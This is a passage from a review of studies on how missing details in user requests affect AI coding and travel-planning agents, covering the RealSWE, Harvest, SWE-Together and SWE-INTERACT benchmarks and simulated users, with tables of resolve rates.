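so a misreading that began with a gap in the request accounts for about 12% of the episodes. This is a share of the visible trouble, and it gives no estimate of how many requests have gaps. If the agent guesses correctly, or the developer quietly fixes the code by hand, the log contains no complaint to count. The causes are also hard to judge from a conversation. GPT-5.4's labels for them matched those of human experts in 72% of a sample.

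Laboratory studies can record more than the chat. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers adding features to an unfamiliar web application with GitHub Copilot. All ten worked from the same written specification, and together they sent 380 prompts. The researchers coded each prompt for the context it supplied and the constraints it set, but reported the results only for groups of participants.

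The developers included quite different information from the same document in their prompts. Four passed many of the tests and could explain their work well, and 42.4% of their prompts described what they wanted in terms of the interface. Another four, who did less well on both measures, more often specified data values and rules (30.0% of prompts) or offered their own diagnosis of a fault (10.8%). One participant pasted test results into about a quarter of the prompts, and another often pasted error messages.

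This is weak evidence about what people forget, because the participants could copy from the full specification. It does suggest that people omit different details even when the task is the same. A collection built by always deleting the same kind of detail would represent only some of these developers.

### Travellers who find out what they want

Outside programming, the evidence is mostly descriptive. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight frequent travellers and nine travel agents. The travellers also tried two AI planning tools on trips they were considering.

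Some users couldn't have written a complete request. One traveller knew roughly what kind of hotel she liked but found the idea too abstract to express in keywords or filters, so she preferred to browse until she recognised a suitable place. Another said of the early stages of planning, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Travel agents send out forms to collect such details, but clients often ignore them or leave them incomplete.

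Other preferences became clear only when the travellers saw examples. A mother who wanted a child-friendly restaurant hadn't asked for a quiet one, but she ruled out a restaurant that a reviewer called the noisiest they had ever visited, because the noise would scare her child. Another traveller had mentioned a general interest in museums, and realised he wanted some variety when an AI tool put four museums into a three-day plan.

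Even the basic facts of a trip can change. One traveller moved her dates to catch the whale-watching season. *Ask-before-Plan* deletes the departure date, among other details, on the assumption that the user has a fixed date and will supply it when asked. If asked for her date, this traveller might have done better to ask when the whales would be there.

Good travel agents expect clients to leave out details. One asks clients about memorable past trips to work out their priorities. A client who remembers a particular dinner in Paris, for example, probably cares about food. Another responds to "I like hiking" by asking whether the client means an easy paved path or a dirt track through the mountains. The AI tools mostly produced itineraries from what the travellers told them.

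Sun and colleagues recruited the travellers through their university and don't report how often each situation occurs. None of the studies discussed here measures which details shoppers, travellers or people using an office assistant leave out. When researchers delete a colour, a budget or a payment amount, they rely largely on their own judgement of what somebody might forget.

### A missing detail may not exist yet

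A simulated user can state a deleted detail at once because the full task specifies it. Such a user has a *withheld preference*, one that is settled but missing from the request. The hotel guest who had to browse had an *unformed preference*, which she still needed to work out.

Kim and colleagues make a similar point about programmers, who may leave out the desired behaviour because they don't realise it is useful or aren't sure what it should be. For example, in the spreadsheet task with the sky-blue header cells, a real user might ask for a new background colour without naming one, and the agent might ask which colour to use.

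| The user's situation | Likely reply | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Has chosen a colour but forgot to mention it | "Sky blue." | a direct question |
| Thinks the colour is obvious | "The same as last month, of course." | looking at last month's spreadsheet |
| Didn't realise that the colour mattered | "Does it make a difference?" | explaining what depends on the choice |
| Hasn't decided | "I'm not sure." | showing a few examples |

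Most simulated users behave like the person in the first row. This can make questions look more useful than they are in practice, since real users can't always answer them. It can also make guesses look worse, since a user with no colour in mind might be happy with grey.

Assuming that users already know all their requirements may favour the wrong kind of question. In ChatShop, GPT-3.5 did much better when it asked ordinary questions than when it showed the shopper a product for comparison. The simulated shopper already had a full list of requirements, so asking directly was an efficient way to obtain them. Someone who needs to see a few pairs of sandals before forming an opinion might get more help from being shown products.

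Researchers can't easily tell from existing logs whether a user left a preference out of the request or formed it later. Baumann and colleagues use the label "correction" both when a user supplies missing information and when a user changes the requirements partway through. They also used GPT-5.4 to identify users who changed their overall goal during a session, which happened in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. These figures are rough, because the model's descriptions of users agreed with human judgements in only 69 of 100 sessions. The figures also exclude users who kept the same goal but hadn't settled the details.

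Researchers could learn more by interviewing users before the agent starts work. Suppose they asked a user which colour the header should be. If the user named one immediately, then the user had a colour in mind and left it out of the request. If the user had no answer, there would be no colour preference to give a simulated user.

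## Does matching deletions to real requests change the results?

People who ask a coding agent for help usually describe the problem and little else. Kim and colleagues built RealSWE to measure how much the missing information matters. It pairs issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with versions cut down to resemble real requests.

### From GitHub issue to casual request

GPT-5.4 did most of the editing. Before sorting an issue's text into fields, it removed headings and other leftover template text from GitHub's issue forms, because a heading can mislead a model about the text below it. When it later rewrote the fields in a casual style, it had instructions not to change code, error messages or file paths.

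A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did the final quality check. It rejected only issues that had text in the wrong field, which left 192 bug reports and 189 feature requests.

The table shows how the team would shorten one of the bug reports, about the plotting library Matplotlib. The first and last texts come from the published request, and the three in between are invented.

| Order of removal | Field | Text |
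|---|---|---|
| First | Additional information | attn @ericpre |
| Second | Environment | Matplotlib 3.5 on Linux |
| Third | Steps to reproduce | plot points from 10 to 20 and turn on the selector |
| Fourth | Desired behaviour | the axis should keep its old limits |
| Never | Problem statement | "Fix interactive SpanSelector forcing the axes limits to include 0" |

The first deletion removes nothing the agent needs, since the text only alerts a developer. The fourth removes little, because the problem statement already implies that the axis shouldn't stretch to zero. In another published request, the documentation tool Sphinx reports a duplicate glossary term because two entries differ only in their capital letters. The user wants the error fixed, but an agent could either treat the entries as two terms or merge them into one. With a sentence about the desired behaviour, the agent would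 know which to do.

For the main benchmark, Kim and colleagues used one version of each issue and chose the mix of versions to roughly match the proportions they had found in real requests. In 278 cases the agent gets only the problem statement, and in 103 it also gets the additional information.

The match with real requests is only approximate. About 12% of real requests contain more than this, and the benchmark has none like them. GPT-5.4's target style was also always casual, imperative, confident and without "I". Each trait is the most common choice among real users, but only 51% of their requests are imperative, so at most about half can have all four.

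### How much seven models lost

The team ran each model three times on the original issues and three times on the realistic versions. All the models used the same simple agent program, which could run commands but not ask questions.

| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
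| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The average fall was 6.4 percentage points, with 9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. Feature requests probably lost less because a description of the new feature already includes the behaviour the user wants.

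On average, the models lost 14% of their original scores, less than in other experiments with shortened software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22% of its score on the issues that Edwards and Schuster used, and an agent lost 46% when Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed categories of information such as error messages and expected behaviour. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differ. But RealSWE keeps any error message that is part of the problem statement, which may partly explain the smaller loss, since an agent can learn a lot from an error message.

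Kim and colleagues also report that realistic requests can change the ranking of models. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The evidence is weak. MiMo's lead over Qwen is half a point, less than the variation between runs. The team found a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between the two models, but only by counting an issue as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. With the averages in the table, the shift is 1.5 points. They also singled out this pair from 21, and among that many pairs, one may well show a shift by chance.

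### Which missing field does the damage?

The team removed the fields one at a time and tested four of the models on each version. The table shows the average of the models' published scores for bug reports.

| Version of the bug report | Resolve rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 56.2% | |
| All five fields, casual style | 56.2% | 0.0 |
| Without additional information | 54.5% | −1.7 |
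| Also without environment | 55.2% | +0.7 |
| Also without steps to reproduce | 54.4% | −0.8 |
| Also without desired behaviour | 46.4% | −8.0 |

Removing the first three fields lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and none of those removals caused a significant drop for any model. Removing the desired behaviour lowered scores by 7.1 to 8.9 points, which was significant for all four models.

One model, MiMo V2.5, seemed to do significantly better without the environment details, but this was probably chance. Its score fell 3.5 points when the additional information was removed and rose 3.3 when the environment details were removed too, so one unlucky set of runs on the version in between would explain both changes.

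For feature requests, removing the additional information did not lower average performance, but removing the motivation lowered it by 3.4 points. Much of that drop came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points. The losses for the other three models were too small to be significant.

The casual style did not change scores for bug fixes on average. Scores for feature requests were 1.8 points lower with it, but the difference wasn't significant for any model. The style may still have a small effect on feature requests.

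### Does the order of removal matter?

The desired behaviour was always deleted last, so steps to reproduce might have seemed useless only because the agent already knew what the user wanted. To check this, Kim and colleagues ran the two DeepSeek models on further combinations of fields. The averages below are calculated from the published scores and differences.

| Fields besides the problem statement | Without desired behaviour | With desired behaviour | Gain |
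|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 54.7% | 8.0 |
| Steps | 47.8% | 55.8% | 8.0 |
| Steps and environment | 47.2% | 56.5% | 9.3 |
| Steps, environment and additional information | 49.9% | 57.1% | 7.2 |

The desired behaviour was worth seven to nine points in every row. Without it, the other three fields together added only about three points.

The size of a deletion is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Agents did worse on bug reports with four of the five fields (49.9%) than on reports with just the problem and the desired behaviour (54.7%). Researchers who want mild and severe versions of a task have to run agents on each version and measure how much the deletion hurts, rather than assume that cutting 60% of the text hurts more than cutting 20%.

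The desired behaviour may matter less outside this benchmark, however. Each SWE-Bench Pro task has a separate list of requirements specifying the behaviour that the tests check. The team merged this list into the issue before sorting it, so the "desired behaviour" in these tasks may be far more exact than anything a user would type. At least 171 of the 381 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, since that many involve languages other than Python and SWE-bench Verified has only Python. Separate results for the two sources would show how much of the eight points depends on these lists.

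Other features of the design may have made the shortened requests too easy. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks include a description of the functions to write, which the agents still received. A person who fills in every part of an issue form probably also writes a fuller problem statement than a hurried user. The team tried to add tasks from DeepSWE, but only 19 of its 113 tasks had all the fields, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of those even with the original text.

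Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the seven models were not the strongest available. A stronger model may infer what the user wants better, which would shrink the loss. Agents also couldn't ask for the desired behaviour, although one short question might have recovered it.

### Starting from real sessions

Another way to make requests realistic is to use ones that people actually typed. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a built-in agent, takes the tasks in its benchmark, CursorBench, from users' sessions. One task is just a pasted error trace and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*.

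No researcher had to guess what a user might omit from that request, but there is no complete version to compare it with. The best score on CursorBench 4.1 is 65.4%, by Gemini 4 Neon at its highest reasoning setting, and nobody can tell how many of the failures came from missing details. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, and Cursor revises them between versions. Version 4.1 changed some problems and gave agents more time, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

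*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Harvest benchmark, which also uses developers' exact words. The benchmark pairs 132 requests to an internal coding assistant with the code changes that followed and with tests for those changes. The developers use internal names without explaining them, or tell the agent to copy an existing example. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks.

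Harvest is less useful for studying omissions than its source suggests. To be sure what each developer wanted, Jha and colleagues kept only code changes that came from a single conversation containing a single request. They also dropped requests that tests couldn't reliably assess. They acknowledge that this filtering removes ambiguous and underspecified requests, so the benchmark probably favours clearer ones. The code is private, but they published their method so that other companies can build similar benchmarks.

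One of their experiments does show how an agent can make up for what a request omits. Developers at Meta write files that explain the code base's conventions. Giving these files to a basic agent program raised its solve rate by 6.4 points but didn't help a program with better tools for searching and checking code. The effect of a missing detail therefore depends on the agent's tools as well as the request.

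*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a more open alternative, with public code and 109 tasks from recorded sessions. The researchers started with 11,260 sessions and kept fewer than 1%, because a usable session needs a recoverable copy of the project, a clear goal and a result that someone can check. A simulated user has the original user's later messages and sends one only when the new agent's work calls for it. A language model then grades the final code against a fixed list of goals. Since each task begins with only one version of the request, the benchmark can't show what a fuller opening message would have changed.

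### Spreading the details over several messages

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the complete task as a baseline and compares it with a version that a simulated user reveals gradually. It uses 75 tasks from three software benchmarks and gives each agent either the full text or a conversation with the simulated user. The user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code, and adds or corrects requirements. It is terse and demanding, to imitate the most common type of user in SWE-chat. The same tests score both versions.

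Averaged over two simulated users, GPT-5.5's score fell from 48.0% to 24.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 50.7% to 26.7%. The team also tried a plainer simulated user that gives the requirements when asked. The table shows the results when Claude Opus 4.7 simulated both kinds of user.

| Agent's model | Full task at once | Plain user | Terse user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
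| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

These drops are much larger than those in RealSWE, but they don't measure the effect of missing information alone. By the end of a conversation, the user has normally supplied most of the details. In a review of failed runs, about a third of the causes were technical mistakes and another third were requirements that the agent had received and forgotten. In about 12%, the user had never mentioned a necessary requirement, so the agent wasn't at fault.

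For the first four models, most of the drop also appeared with the plain user, so the terse manner explains only a small part of it. The simulated user may lose exact details when it rephrases the task, or the extra work of saving plans and responding to feedback may hinder the agent.

Splitting a task into several messages doesn't necessarily lower the resolve rate. Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro issues into three messages each, keeping every requirement and the exact technical wording. This roughly doubled the cost for the four models they tested but didn't consistently change the resolve rate. The contrast suggests that vague, altered or late requirements hurt agents in the other experiment more than the number of messages did. Fixed messages make the comparison easy to repeat, but a scripted user can't object when the agent makes a mistake.

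King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, measure how much a simulated user's replies help a model resolve issues. The simulated user runs on a public model. Its first message contains little more than the issue's title, but it can draw on the full issue when it replies. On a sample of 50 issues, they compared this user with one that never replied after the first message. Without the replies, the resolve rate fell by 28 points for GPT-5-mini, 14 for GPT-5, 12 for Qwen 3 Coder and 10 for Devstral 2 Small. The comparison doesn't include runs with the full issue, so it can't show how much of the loss from withholding details the replies recovered.

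Human reviewers found that the simulated user stayed faithful to the issue and to its own limits in 97.5% of conversations, so its answers are reliable, though they may not be realistic.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested realism more directly. They gave several simulated users the beginnings of 89 recorded sessions and had a language model rate, from 0 to 100, how closely each simulated user's next reply matched the real user's. Their own simulator scored 53.2, the SWE-Together design 51.3 and the SWE-Interact design 35.0. They had to adapt the SWE-Interact design to recorded sessions, so its score may not reflect how it performs on its own benchmark.

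The simulators also made different kinds of mistakes when they talked to new agents. In 53% of conversations, the simulator with the SWE-Interact design asked for something earlier than the real user had, and in 70% it asked for extra work. The simulator with the SWE-Together design usually waited for the right moment, but in 96% of conversations it at least once simply accepted the agent's work or told the agent to continue, often because no recorded message fitted the new situation.

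These differences can affect an agent's score. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 as the terse user, Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 22.7% to 30.7%, while Sonnet 4.6's fell from 20.0% to 17.6%. The tasks and tests stayed the same. With only 75 tasks, some of this may be chance, but the eight-point rise is as large as the biggest overall loss in RealSWE.
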